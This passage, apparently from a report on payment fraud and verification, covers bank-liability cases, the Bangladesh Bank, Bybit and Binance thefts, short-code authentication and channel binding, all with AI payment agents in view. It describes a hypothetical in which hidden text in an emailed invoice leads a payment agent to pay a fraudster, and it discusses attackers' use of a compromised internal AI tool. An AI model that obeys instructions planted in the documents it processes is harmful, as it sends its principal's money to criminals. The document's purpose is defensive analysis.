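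In *Brief in Opposition*, their Supreme Court filing for the credit union, Bredehoft and Pratt (2025) stressed that Studco had paid "without telephoning Olympic Steel to confirm the change". They also described a narrow claim that the code can give a payer against its own bank if that bank never warned the customer that payments may be made by account number alone. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling*, 2025). However, Hardy, Phillips and colleagues note in *Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes, Requires Actual Knowledge* (2025) that some courts have reached different outcomes in fraud cases against banks.

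The ruling gives a payer a strong reason to make the phone call. It gives the receiving bank much less reason to act on a mismatch, because the bank can be liable only if an employee reads the warning. Judge James Wynn's separate opinion illustrates this. The credit union's compliance manager began investigating Taylor's account in late October, after two attempted overseas transfers set off a sanctions alert. More than $150,000 of Studco's money arrived after that, and Wynn thought a court could infer that someone had learned of the mismatch by then. He still ruled for the credit union, because in his reading Studco could claim only against its own bank.

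The majority argued that checking every discrepancy by hand would bring the payment system to a standstill. That is convincing for clerks reading thousands of reports after the money has arrived, but much less so for automatic checks made before the payment leaves, since Britain runs two million of those a day. The judges, however, had to apply the statute as it stood.

### When the agent pays the fraudster

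In both American cases, people read the emails and believed them. Arzu Abbasova's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, written in December 2026 for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, considers a case in which nobody did. A microbusiness lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays. The owner has not clicked on anything or personally approved the payment.

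In Britain, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 require banks to promptly refund payments that the customer did not authorise. Since October 2024, a separate scheme has also required banks to reimburse most victims of APP fraud, where the customer authorised the payment but was deceived.

Under the unauthorised-payment rules, the bank can argue that the owner authorised the payment, because the law lets a customer consent in advance without approving each transaction, and the owner knowingly gave the agent power to pay invoices. The owner can reply that permission to pay a supplier's invoice does not cover a payment caused by a stranger's hidden instruction. Abbasova distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from a wider discretion to choose who gets paid, and finds that the rules do not settle which a customer grants by setting up an agent.

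The reimbursement scheme covers consumers, charities and microenterprises, so this business would qualify. However, the scheme's definition of a scam requires the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into sending the money. The bank can point out that the fraudster deceived software and that the owner knew nothing about the invoice. On the other side, the fraudster acted dishonestly, the money went to someone the owner never meant to pay, and the owner wrongly believed that the supplier was being paid. It would be odd if a victim lost protection because the fraudster deceived them through a tool, but the scheme's rules don't specify what happens when software is the target.

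The owner can make both claims, arguing that the payment was unauthorised because it fell outside the consent or, if it fell inside, that it was an authorised payment obtained by deception. To defeat both, the bank has to treat the agent's decision as the owner's own for consent but not for deception. That looks unfair, but the wording may allow it, because the rules on unauthorised payments depend on what the customer agreed to, while the rules on deception depend on whom the fraudster deceived.

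The reimbursement scheme does not cover larger firms, so the buyer who owed £48,000 in the earlier example could use it only if it were a microenterprise. Its loss would then be within the limit, which Freshfields (2026), a law firm, gives as £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks would each pay half. Freshfields suggests that regulators might deal with fraud through agents in a similar way. It also warns that the banks' total exposure could be large, because agents can authorise many payments quickly.

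The case for making banks pay is that they can run name checks, delay suspicious transfers and close mule accounts, which a small business cannot. Unlike the *Studco* rule, the 50:50 split also gives the receiving bank a reason to check who is opening its accounts. The case against is that the bank did not choose the agent. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from an American banking conference that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer authorised. Some American banks have responded by restricting outside agents' access to accounts, partly over liability, according to International Business Times UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (2026).

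The agent's developer and the payment app could also bear the loss. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, another law firm's analysis, warns that each company in the chain may describe itself as only a technical intermediary, so that every contract places responsibility on someone else. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

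In the EU, liability for a misdirected transfer depends partly on the name check. Under Regulation 2024/886, a payer's bank must refund a transfer that went to the wrong account because the bank failed to offer the check. A bank that met its obligations is not liable when the customer supplied the wrong account number. A euro-area firm whose agent pays despite a "no match" may therefore lose both the payment and the right to a refund. Britain used a similar idea during its rollout, when the six banking groups got extra time during the pandemic after assuring the regulator that they would reimburse customers whose losses a name check would have prevented.

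Until the rules are clearer, a firm's best protection is to define the agent's authority narrowly, for instance as permission to pay only existing suppliers at the accounts on file. A payment to a new account would then fall outside what the firm agreed to. The firm would have to prove that limit, perhaps with a signed record of what it had authorised, and the bank could still object that nobody had told it about the limit.

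## Thefts in which the confirmation was falsified

Callbacks and name checks protect a payer only if the fraudster cannot falsify the reply. In February 2016 thieves who had broken into Bangladesh's central bank tampered with the printouts that should have shown staff the false payments. In February 2025 thieves changed what the staff of Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, saw on screen as they approved a transfer. The largest of the three thefts took place in October 2026 at Binance, another cryptocurrency exchange, where the attackers used one of the firm's own AI tools on their way to the system that signs transfers. US authorities blame North Korean hackers for all three. North Korea has rejected the accusation over Binance, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026).

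### Bangladesh Bank, February 2016

Banks send each other payment orders through SWIFT, a cooperative that runs a messaging network. Bangladesh Bank kept part of its dollar reserves at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sent it instructions through SWIFT. The attackers started by emailing the bank's staff and took about a year to reach the computers connected to SWIFT. On the night of Thursday 4 February they used operators' credentials to order 35 payments worth $951 million.

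This was an endpoint takeover: the orders came from the bank's real terminal, so the New York Fed had no technical reason to doubt them. It first rejected all 35 because they lacked the names of intermediary banks, but accepted five when the attackers corrected and resent them.

Staff at Bangladesh Bank checked paper copies of its SWIFT messages, which a printer attached to the system produced around the clock. According to a study published in April 2016 by BAE Systems, a British defence and security company, the attackers' malware changed two bytes of the SWIFT software on the bank's server so that a security test always passed. This gave the malware access to the message database. It could then delete records of the attackers' orders, alter recorded balances and replace confirmations with doctored copies before they were printed.

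- Order: the bank's SWIFT server → SWIFT network → New York Fed
- Confirmation: New York Fed → SWIFT network → **the same server** → printer

In the 2016 Bangladesh Bank theft, the printed SWIFT confirmations seemed to be a separate channel, but they all came from the machine the attackers controlled. On Friday, a weekend day in Bangladesh, an official found that the printer had produced nothing, and staff assumed it was an ordinary breakdown. The New York Fed's questions about the payments also came over SWIFT, so the same fault delayed them.

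Two accidents prevented a much larger loss. Four of the five accepted orders were for accounts at a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and "Jupiter" was also the name of a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. Reuters reported that the match led the New York Fed to look more closely at the other 30 orders, worth about $850 million, and hold them. The fifth accepted order sent $20 million to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka and misspelled "foundation" as "fandation". Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment along, queried it, and the money came back. The remaining $81 million reached Manila, and most of it disappeared through casinos.

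On Saturday, about a day and a half after the theft, staff got the printer working and printed New York's questions. They emailed, phoned and faxed New York, which was closed for the weekend. Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines, and on Tuesday the Manila branch released most of the money even though a request to stop it had arrived.

SWIFT responded with compulsory security controls for its customers, such as isolating the machines that connect to its network. In late 2016 it also introduced Daily Validation Reports, which it compiles from its own records of the messages a bank has sent and received. The reports list totals by currency and country, the largest payments, and new combinations of parties. SWIFT delivers them by a route separate from the payment system, so that compliance staff, for instance, can compare them with the bank's books. A thief who controls the bank's server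 can still falsify those books but has no access to SWIFT's records.

The reports arrive the next day, and one delivered in Dhaka on a Friday would have helped only if somebody was on duty to read it. SWIFT has since added a service that can hold a suspicious message before it is sent, and the New York Fed has opened a 24-hour line for other central banks.

### Bybit, February 2025

Bybit lost $1.46 billion in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, on 21 February 2025 (figure from *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Communications of the ACM). The ether was in a cold wallet, meaning the signing keys were kept on offline devices. The wallet was a program on the blockchain that released money only when three authorised people had signed.

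The signers prepared their transactions on a web page run by a supplier called Safe. The page assembled each transaction, displayed it and passed it to each signer's hardware wallet, a small device that holds the private key. The attackers did not need the keys. Investigators for Safe and Bybit found that the attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer on 4 February. Two days before the theft, they used the developer's access to change the page's code so that it behaved differently only when Bybit's wallet was involved.

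The signers saw a routine transfer to another of Bybit's wallets. Their devices received a different transaction, which replaced the cold wallet's program with one the attackers had written. After the third signature, the attackers could empty the wallet without further approval. They restored the signing website's clean code about two minutes later.

- Order: **Safe's web page** → hardware wallet → Ethereum
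- Confirmation: **Safe's web page** → signer's screen

Requiring three signers protects against one dishonest or careless person, but all three relied on the same page. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* similarly notes that the attackers compromised only the interface that signers trusted, not the wallet's program.

The hardware wallets had their own screens, which the web page could not alter. But the devices could not translate this kind of transaction into words, so they showed a digest, a string of 64 characters computed from the transaction's details. Approving a transaction in this form is called blind signing, because the signer cannot tell from the digest where the money is going.

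A digest is still useful to someone who can calculate it separately. In simplified form, the calculation is

d = H(wallet, recipient, amount, instructions, type of operation, sequence number)

where H is a hash function. Changing any input gives a different result, and nobody can in practice find a second transaction with the same digest. Before signing, a signer can take the transfer the treasury department actually ordered, enter its details on another computer and compare the result with the digest on the device. At Bybit the two would have differed, for one thing because the "type of operation" was one that let outside code run with the wallet's own powers.

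The comparison can miss a malicious transaction if the second computer fetches the details from the supplier's server, because it may then calculate the digest of the malicious version and the two strings will match. The sequence number should instead come from the blockchain, and everything else from the firm's own payment order. Software should compare the strings, because people are bad at comparing 64 characters and tend to look at the beginning and end. Some device makers now try to show transactions in readable form instead, which is easier for the signer but requires them to trust whoever wrote the description that the device displays.

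An agent that approves transfers through a supplier's interface faces the same risk as Bybit's signers, and so does a person looking at a confirmation screen for an agent's purchase. An agent's payment software could recompute the digest every time, which people under time pressure won't do. This check, like the other payment checks, should run outside the language model.

### Binance, October 2026

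Binance published its account of the theft on 3 November. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, quotes it at length and uses its labels for the three engineers involved.

In June, Engineer A, who worked on the exchange's wallets, clicked a malicious search advert and installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a Mac program for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. By then the attackers had learned what work A and A's colleagues did, and Binance could not undo that. In September, someone posing as a project director contacted Engineer B through a recruitment site. After interviews that included a video call with a supposed chief executive, B downloaded a coding test onto a work computer (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). The test contained malware that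 B's security software missed.

On 20 October the attackers used B's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of A and a third engineer, C. On A's machine they found a token that let its holder deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. On 29 October they logged in to C's computer, used A's stolen credentials to deploy a container and ran a script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's hot wallets, which are connected to the internet. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, they took 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five of those wallets. Later transfers of other currencies brought the total to about $6.3 billion.

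- Order: **script deployed with a stolen staff token** → signing service → blockchains
- Confirmation: the signing service's signature, obtained by **the same script**

In the theft Binance describes, the attackers could get a valid signature on request, and a blockchain treats a valid signature as proof that the owner agreed. The signature was therefore the confirmation, and nobody in Binance's description was looking at a false screen. The wallet service had no second record to consult, such as a list of customer-requested withdrawals kept by a system that the wallet engineers' credentials could not reach. Binance has since strengthened the service's risk controls, and the changes might include something of this kind.

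The Ethereum part of the theft shows how little a signature proves. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* reports from the public record that at 20:20 UTC a transaction carried 50 signed authorisations that handed a large hot wallet to the attackers' code, and that one call emptied the wallet four minutes later. An early analysis by the security firm Blockaid, published in Chinese in FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026), concluded that the attackers had a copy of the wallet's private key. Binance's later account points to the signing service, through which the attackers could have obtained the signatures without holding the key, and the blockchain record looks the same in both cases.

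The authorisations also made the theft hard to stop. The Korea Times reports that Binance suspended withdrawals, but this did not affect the control the attackers already had on the blockchain, and staff had to write new procedures to revoke it. The last unauthorised transfer took place at 23:56, almost four hours after the first.

### The part played by the AI tool

Binance, the victim, lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. According to its report, the attackers reached the tool through Engineer B's computer on 20 October and used it in taking over two more engineers' machines. Binance says it has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

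These statements leave open what kind of tool it was, what it had permission to do and whether a language model made any decision that mattered. They fit several attacks, which have different remedies. The attackers may have used an assistant under B's login to do things that B was allowed to do, which would be another endpoint takeover. They may instead have planted text that steered the assistant while it worked for A and C, which would be a prompt injection. Or they may have altered the tool's software so that it passed malware to colleagues, in which case the model need not have done anything.

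Some reports go further than the account. Constantin writes in the opening sentence that the hackers used the tool to take control of the exchange's wallets, but the chronology in the same article connects the tool only with the two developers' systems, nine days before the theft. Richard Teng, Binance's co-chief executive, listed "AI techniques" among the attackers' methods, according to Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026). He could have meant the hijacked tool or AI the attackers brought themselves. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) rightly notes that the incident report does not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft.

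Ori Segal, whose company Cybore makes software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, thinks the tool was the only new part of the hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he argues that no other step needed a model. He seems right about those other steps, because poisoned downloads, fake recruiters and reused credentials are all old techniques. His argument doesn't settle whether the step on 20 October needed a model.

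On 28 November, co-chief executive Yi He said that Binance had loosened some permissions during the year's AI push, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push*. The exchange now plans to limit staff to the information their jobs require and to bring in three outside security companies for audits. The tool may therefore have had more access than it needed, but nothing shows that the attackers relied on the loosened permissions. Binance first mentioned one engineer's laptop and later "additional points of breach", and its findings are still subject to independent review.

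### Finding out afterwards

| | Intrusion began | What revealed the theft | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank | About a year earlier | New York's questions, once the printer worked | About a day and a half |
| Bybit | 17 days earlier, at the supplier | Staff saw that the ether was gone | About half an hour |
| Binance | June, almost five months earlier | Alerts about large transfers | About 20 minutes for Blockaid; the same evening for Binance |

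Binance's figure for Blockaid is measured from the first XRP transfer. Blockaid raised its alert within two minutes of the large Ethereum transfer at 20:24.

Blockchains are public, so outsiders could notice the later thefts quickly. But a blockchain payment is final within minutes, while the Manila money sat in bank accounts for days. Discovery helps only if it comes before the money is out of reach. Companies that issue digital dollars can freeze them, but ether has no issuer that could freeze it. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the Binance money, or 45%, had been frozen or intercepted.

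The intrusions went unnoticed for much longer than the thefts, apart from the June infection at Binance. An organisation therefore has more time to catch the attackers before any money moves, but it has to look for different signs.

Reconciliation is the most dependable way to find false payments. It compares two records of the same transactions kept by different parties, usually a firm's own ledger and its bank's statement. Every payment on the statement should match one in the ledger, and the closing balances should agree. The comparison is useless if both records pass through the compromised machine, as they did in Dhaka. A firm should not rely on the agent that pays its invoices for the morning report, because an attacker who controls the agent can falsify both the payments and the report. Separate software should fetch the bank's statement with credentials that the paying agent doesn't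 have and send any differences to a person. Daily reconciliation suits bank transfers that can still be recalled, but an agent that pays in cryptocurrency needs a check before each large transfer.

A missing report is harder to notice than a wrong figure. An empty printer tray could have meant a paper jam, a quiet night or a theft. The usual remedy is for the sender to issue a report every day, even if there were no payments, so that a missing report isn't mistaken for good news. The sender also numbers its messages so that a gap shows when one has gone missing. An agent should likewise follow up a supplier's missing acknowledgement with an out-of-band check.

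Segal points out that an engineer who ran a fake employer's coding test has a reason not to report it, because the report would reveal the job search. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish employees for such reports. He has no evidence that anyone at Binance stayed silent for this reason, but companies would lose little by making the promise.

Mismatched records can expose an intrusion before any theft. At Binance the attackers used Engineer A's credentials from Engineer C's computer. A system that recorded which machine each credential belonged to might have flagged this in the hours before the first transfer, if the attackers hadn't also disguised the machine. Anyone comparing the code on Safe's web page with the published version would have found a difference during the two days before the Bybit theft. Such comparisons produce false alarms, because staff change computers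 and suppliers update their pages. A firm that ignores the alarms will be in the same position as the credit union that left its name warnings unread. Software can at least hold the payment until someone has checked the mismatch.

The Bybit attackers restored the clean page within minutes, but copies of the malicious code survived in the signers' browsers, which let investigators reconstruct the attack. To protect evidence from this kind of cleanup, an agent's logs should go straight to storage where the agent can add entries but not edit or delete them.

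## Short codes compared over a second channel

The checks described so far depend on something the payer already had, such as a phone number on file or the firm's own payment order. Two parties who have never dealt with each other have nothing like that, but they can still detect a man in the middle by comparing short codes that their devices calculate from the encryption keys. They have to compare the codes over a second channel in which the attacker can't forge messages.

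The keys usually come from a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Both devices know a large prime p and a smaller number g. One device picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The other picks b and sends g^b mod p. Each raises the value it received to the power of its own secret, which gives both the same key, g^(ab) mod p. An eavesdropper who sees both exchanged values cannot feasibly work out the key.

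A man in the middle carries out a separate key exchange with each party and ends up sharing a different key with each. Each device derives its code from its own key, so the two codes will almost certainly differ. The codes don't have to be secret, because the attacker gains nothing by reading them.

### ZRTP, message by message

ZRTP is a protocol for encrypted internet calls that relies on such a code. Zimmermann, Johnston and Callas (2011), in *ZRTP*, set out the messages that the two phones exchange:

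1. Hello: each phone lists the algorithms it supports and gives its identifier, and the other phone acknowledges.
2. Commit: the phone that sends this message becomes the initiator. It generates its secret and its public value but holds the public value back. It sends only a hash of the later message that will contain it, combined with the other phone's Hello.
3. DHPart1: the other phone, the responder, sends its public value.
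4. DHPart2: the initiator reveals its public value. The responder hashes this message and ends the call if the result differs from the hash in Commit.
5. Confirm1, Confirm2 and Conf2ACK: the phones confirm that they have derived the same keys, and encrypted speech begins.

Both phones then display a code, and the callers read it to each other. The code is either two words, each from a list of 256, which gives 65,536 possibilities (16 bits), or four characters from an alphabet of 32, which gives 1,048,576 (20 bits).

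The Commit message makes such short codes safe. When the attacker acts as the initiator, they must commit to a public value before the responder reveals one. When they act as the responder, they must send theirs while the initiator's is still hidden. Whichever exchange the attacker finishes first, the code for the other depends on a value they haven't seen, so the two codes can match only by chance. That chance is one in 65,536 for a 16-bit code and about one in a million for a 20-bit code. A failed attempt also alerts the callers to the attacker.

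Without Commit, the attacker could collect both callers' public values before choosing any of their own, and then search offline for a match. Trying 256 values for each caller would give 65,536 pairs, each with a one in 65,536 chance of producing the same 16-bit code, so the attacker could expect to find about one match. A 20-bit code would take 1,024 values for each caller, which a computer can try in seconds. The callers would then read out identical codes with the attacker still in the middle.

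ZRTP phones also keep a secret from each call and mix it into the keys for the next. An attacker who didn't intercept the first call doesn't have the secret. An attacker who intercepted the first call but misses a later one no longer has the current secret, and the phones warn their users of a mismatch. Callers therefore need to compare the code only once, unless one of them loses the stored secret.

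### The general result

The method also works outside phone calls. In Vaudenay's *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels Based on Short Authenticated Strings* (2005), the sender transmits a message with a commitment to a random number, and the recipient replies with their own random number. The sender then opens the commitment and sends a short code, which combines the two numbers, over the second channel. If the code has k bits and the commitment is sound, an attacker with one attempt succeeds with probability at most about 2^-k.

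Vaudenay requires only that an attacker cannot forge or alter messages on the second channel. The attacker may still overhear, delay, block or replay them. A voicemail or a signed postcard is enough if the recipient recognizes the voice or the signature.

If the attacker can involve the sender in Q sessions and the recipient in R, the bound on the probability of a successful attack rises to about Q × R × 2^-k. Vaudenay calculates that 15 bits are enough for two parties who allow three tries. Protecting one recipient takes 50 bits in a network of about a million devices that each run the protocol a thousand times.

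This matters for agents because software often reconnects automatically after a failure. If an agent retried once a second after every mismatch, an attacker would have an even chance of getting past a 20-bit code in a little over eight days. A person would probably stop retrying much sooner.

### Signal's safety numbers

The recipient of a message may be offline when someone writes to them, so the Signal app fetches the contact's public key from Signal's server. Whoever controls that server could hand out their own key instead and relay the messages. Users can detect this with the safety number, a long number that both can view for their conversation. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* advises them to compare it, or scan each other's QR codes, in person or through another trusted channel.

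Safety numbers have to be long because the keys exist before the conversation starts, so an attacker has plenty of time to search for a key that produces a matching number. Vaudenay puts the length needed for a simple one-way check at 160 bits, or 16 short English words, which few people will want to read aloud.

### How people compare codes

Schröder, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *When SIGNAL hits the Fan*, tested safety checks during a real man-in-the-middle attack. They gave 28 computer science students in Vienna a phone with Signal and asked them to chat with "Bob", a member of the research team in another room. Halfway through, the researchers started the attack. Signal stopped delivering messages and warned that Bob's key had changed. In the instructions, the researchers asked the students to verify Bob's identity and mentioned that they could call him into the room.

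Only seven of the 28 students compared the keys correctly, and eight never found the page that displayed them. The other thirteen wrongly believed that they had verified Bob, six of them because they had accepted the new key in the warning dialogue. Others had met Bob or asked him questions, which the real Bob could answer even with an attacker in the middle. Of the seven who compared the keys correctly, only three suspected an attack, and three others thought the app was broken. The students knew more about computers than most people, and the researchers had told them to verify, so ordinary users would probably do worse. Signal has changed since the study.

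Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Is that you, Alice?*, recruited 36 pairs of people who knew each other. One person in each pair had to send the other a credit card number using WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger in turn, and make sure nobody else could read it. The researchers warned the first 12 pairs about threats in general, and these pairs compared keys successfully in 14% of attempts. Most of them instead made video calls or asked questions only their friend could answer. The other 24 pairs also read slides explaining that they needed to compare keys, and they succeeded in 79% of attempts.

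Viber did best among the instructed pairs, at 96%, against 79% for WhatsApp and 63% for Messenger. Viber guides users through a call and displays the key while they talk. On average, participants took 3.2 minutes to find the check and another 7.8 to complete it. With WhatsApp and Messenger, many participants sent the key through the app itself, by text, voice or video. Sending it by text gives no protection, because an attacker who controls the connection can replace the key in transit.

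Reading the code aloud is safer only if the listener can tell who is speaking. In *Wiretapping via Mimicry*, Shirvanian and Saxena (2014) played 30 participants three sentences by one speaker, followed by short recordings of spoken codes, and asked whether the voice was the same. For the attackers' recordings, software either converted the attacker's voice to the victim's after training on 50 of the victim's sentences, or cut up codes the victim had read out before and rearranged the pieces.

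| Who or what read the code | Accepted as the same speaker |
|---|---|
| The genuine speaker | 55% |
| A different person | 18% |
| The attacker's voice, converted | 51% |
| The victim's own words, reordered | 78% |

Participants accepted a converted voice almost as often as the real one, and a reordered recording more often than either. They judged strangers' voices from a few seconds of sometimes noisy audio, and most participants weren't native English speakers, so friends on a clear line might do better. But voice cloning has improved a great deal since 2014.

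Zimmermann and colleagues had argued that an attacker who didn't know when or how the callers would read out the code would struggle to insert a false one at the right moment, and that on a video call the lip movements would reveal the attack. Shirvanian and Saxena's software listened for the code and replaced it, without adding any delay when the code was made of digits. When they showed participants a video with a replaced code, only two noticed that the lips didn't match.

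### Two agents and the missing second channel

Software does not have most of these weaknesses. It compares every character and won't treat pressing "accept" as a check. Researchers at Texas A&M designed a phone that transcribes the spoken code and does the comparison itself. Because nobody has to read the code aloud, two agents can compare a full 256-bit hash instead of a short code, which defeats both repeated attempts and offline searches. The payment software should stop on any mismatch, since a correct comparison is of little use if the agent then dismisses the mismatch as a fault, as some of the students did.

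Besides comparing codes, the callers had to recognise each other's voices, which connected the codes to people. An agent's synthetic voice doesn't establish that connection. Zimmermann and colleagues call it "worse than useless" to rely on a robot voice from the other end, because an attacker can easily forge one. Text is easy to forge too. If two agents send each other their codes over the connection they are testing, the attacker can replace each code with the one the recipient expects.

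Agents that use cryptography still need a second channel. *Security without Trusted Third Parties* (2025), which builds on Vaudenay's model, assumes no earlier source of trust except the ability to exchange authenticated strings of, for example, 20 bits. Two agents that share only an internet connection don't have that ability.

For machines such as voicemail systems, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend a digital signature on the code. The signature ties the proof to one connection, because the attacker's two connections produce different codes and the supplier's signature on one does not verify against the other. The buyer's agent still has to obtain the supplier's genuine public key.

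For regular suppliers, the best choice is probably to exchange public keys when the two firms sign a contract, because an attacker who turns up months later is too late to tamper with the exchange. The firms shouldn't exchange the keys by email alone, and they need a rule for replacing them. They should confirm a new key by callback, as they would a new bank account, because whoever controls the key can then change the account.

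Some software skips the exchange and remembers the first key it receives. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, commonly works this way, and it is safe if nobody attacked the first session. An agent making a single purchase from a new seller gets no benefit, because it pays during the first session.

**A public log.** Under key transparency, the operator of a key directory records every change in a log that it can't secretly rewrite. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) describes the version that Signal launched in August. The app regularly looks up its own user's entry, so it would detect a false key. It also looks up a contact's entry when the user asks. Finding one entry in a log of a billion takes at most about 30 steps.

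A dishonest operator could still show the buyer one log and the supplier another. To guard against this, outside auditors sign only one version of each update to the log. According to Trail of Bits (2026), a security firm that runs one of the three auditors, Signal's app requires signatures from all three that are no more than seven days old. A malicious server could therefore maintain two versions for at most a week before users saw warnings.

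Checking keys against a log is attractive for agents because neither party has to contact the other. Meta's engineers (2023) made the same point about WhatsApp's log, which one user can check alone, while scanning a QR code takes two people. Such logs can also handle large numbers of keys. Messenger's log has recorded billions, and Meta publishes a new version about every two minutes (Meta, 2025).

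A log detects false keys after the fact, and a payment may have gone through by then. A buyer's agent could reduce the risk by refusing to make payments based on a key less than, say, ten days old. That is longer than the auditors' seven days and would give the supplier's software time to notice a false entry, if the supplier checks. New suppliers would have to wait for their money, which some won't accept.

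The log also doesn't establish who is behind an entry. Signal warns that its check does not verify real-world identity or prevent account compromise. A log for agents could confirm that everyone sees the same key for a given web address, but a fraudster's lookalike address would also have a consistent entry.

**A registry** could fill that gap. A company register, bank or trade body would check which firm is behind an agent and vouch for its key. This is the only one of these options that gives a buyer evidence of a stranger's legal identity. But anyone who deceives the registry or breaks into it can impersonate any firm on its list, as the attackers did with certificates after breaching DigiNotar. Zimmermann and colleagues designed ZRTP to work without a central authority because they considered setting one up "a painful and often futile experience". A registry that published its entries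 in an audited log would be safer, because a firm could see when someone registered a false key in its name.

The two principals can also compare the code themselves. Eleven minutes is a long time to spend on one message, but it is reasonable for a supplier relationship that lasts years, and the agents can store each other's keys afterwards. During a callback, each principal should read out their code while the other types it in, and the software should compare the codes. A spoken "yes, it matches" is not enough, because Shirvanian and Saxena found that people were no better at spotting forged confirmations than forged codes. If the principals have no number on file, they have the same problem as their agents and will have to meet or get the number from a registry.

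## Channel binding and stolen access tokens

The signed code that Zimmermann and colleagues recommend for machines is an example of channel binding, which makes a proof of identity valid only on the connection where a party gives it. Channel binding prevents an attack that three Nokia researchers described in 2002, in which someone relays another party's login through an encrypted connection.

### The relayed login

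The researchers' example is a phone that joins a Wi-Fi network using its SIM card. The mobile operator sends a random challenge, and the card computes the response from a secret key that it shares only with the operator. For Wi-Fi, designers proposed running this login inside a tunnel, an encrypted connection in which the network proves its identity but the phone does not. Asokan, Nyberg and Niemi (2003), in *Man-in-the-middle in Tunnelled Authentication*, trace how an attacker can take over the login:

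1. The attacker opens a tunnel to the Wi-Fi network, which requests an identity.
2. The attacker poses as a mobile network to the victim's phone, outside any tunnel, and makes the same request. The phone sends its subscriber number, and the attacker forwards it through the tunnel.
3. The Wi-Fi network gets a challenge from the victim's operator and sends it through the tunnel. The attacker forwards it to the phone.
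4. The phone checks the challenge, which really does come from its operator, and responds. The attacker forwards the response.
5. The Wi-Fi network accepts the login and encrypts the session with keys derived from the tunnel. The attacker opened the tunnel and so has those keys.

The attack works without the attacker ever learning the card's secret. *Man-in-the-Middle in Tunnelled Authentication Protocols* (Asokan, Niemi and Nyberg, 2002) calls the tunnel "a step backwards" for login methods that were already secure enough.

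The attack works only if the phone uses the same credential inside and outside tunnels, the tunnel does not authenticate the phone, and the session keys do not depend on the login. Issuing every customer a second credential is rarely practical, and if the tunnel authenticated the phone, the login inside it would be unnecessary. The remaining defense is to tie the login to the tunnel cryptographically.

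Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues note in *Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters* that a relay is possible when a client uses the same credentials on several servers and one of them is malicious, or when it fails to check a server's identity properly. Agents can easily meet these conditions. For example, an agent that logs in to dozens of suppliers with one key gives any dishonest supplier a chance to relay its login to an honest one.

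### Binding a proof to one connection

The standard definition comes from Williams (2007), in *On the Use of Channel Bindings to Secure Channels*. Channel binding establishes that no man in the middle exists between two parties who have authenticated each other at one layer, such as an application's login, but rely on a secure channel at a lower layer, such as TLS. To do this, they confirm that both of them see the same name for the channel. The name can take two forms:

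- A **unique** binding names one particular connection and never recurs.
- An **end-point** binding names the party at the end of the connection, for instance by its certificate, and is the same for every connection to that party.

An end-point binding is easier to use when many of a firm's servers share one certificate. But it can't distinguish a new connection from an old one, and it doesn't protect against an attacker who has the certificate's private key.

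The name doesn't have to be secret, but an attacker must not be able to make two connections have the same name. In older versions of TLS, the server assigned each session an identifier. Williams points out that this identifier would be useless as a binding, because a man in the middle could give the victim the same one that the real server had assigned to the attacker.

Suppose that a supplier's agent logs in to a buyer's server to update its bank details, and that the buyer has had the supplier's public key since the two firms signed a contract. The login has four steps:

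1. The two machines set up a TLS connection. Each calculates a value c from the secrets of that connection.
2. The buyer's server sends a random number n.
3. The supplier's agent returns a signature over n and c together.
4. The server checks the signature against n and its own value of c.

If the supplier's agent has been tricked into connecting to an attacker, there are two TLS connections, each with its own c. The attacker can forward n and the signature, but the signature covers the c from the wrong connection.

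| | c at the supplier's agent | c at the buyer's server | Signature over n alone | Signature over n and c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | 4f9a… | 4f9a… | Accepted | Accepted |
| Man in the middle | 4f9a… | d207… | Accepted | **Rejected** |

The attacker knows both values of c, having taken part in both connections, but cannot sign the second one without the supplier's private key.

Software can still lose this protection by ignoring a failed binding. Williams requires login software to report the failure to the application but allows the login software to complete the login anyway. As with a mismatched code, an agent's payment software should treat the failure as final and never fall back to a login without binding. Binding also doesn't protect a weak password, because an attacker who receives a response computed from the password can test guesses against it offline.

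### How the first TLS binding failed

*Channel Bindings for TLS* (Altman, Williams and Zhu, 2010) standardized a unique binding called "tls-unique". Each side ends a TLS handshake by sending a Finished message, which is a checksum of the handshake computed with the connection's master secret. The encryption keys also come from this secret. The tls-unique value was the first Finished message of the latest handshake. Because the checksum covers everything the two sides had sent in the handshake, including the server's certificate, it seemed impossible for two connections to have the same value.

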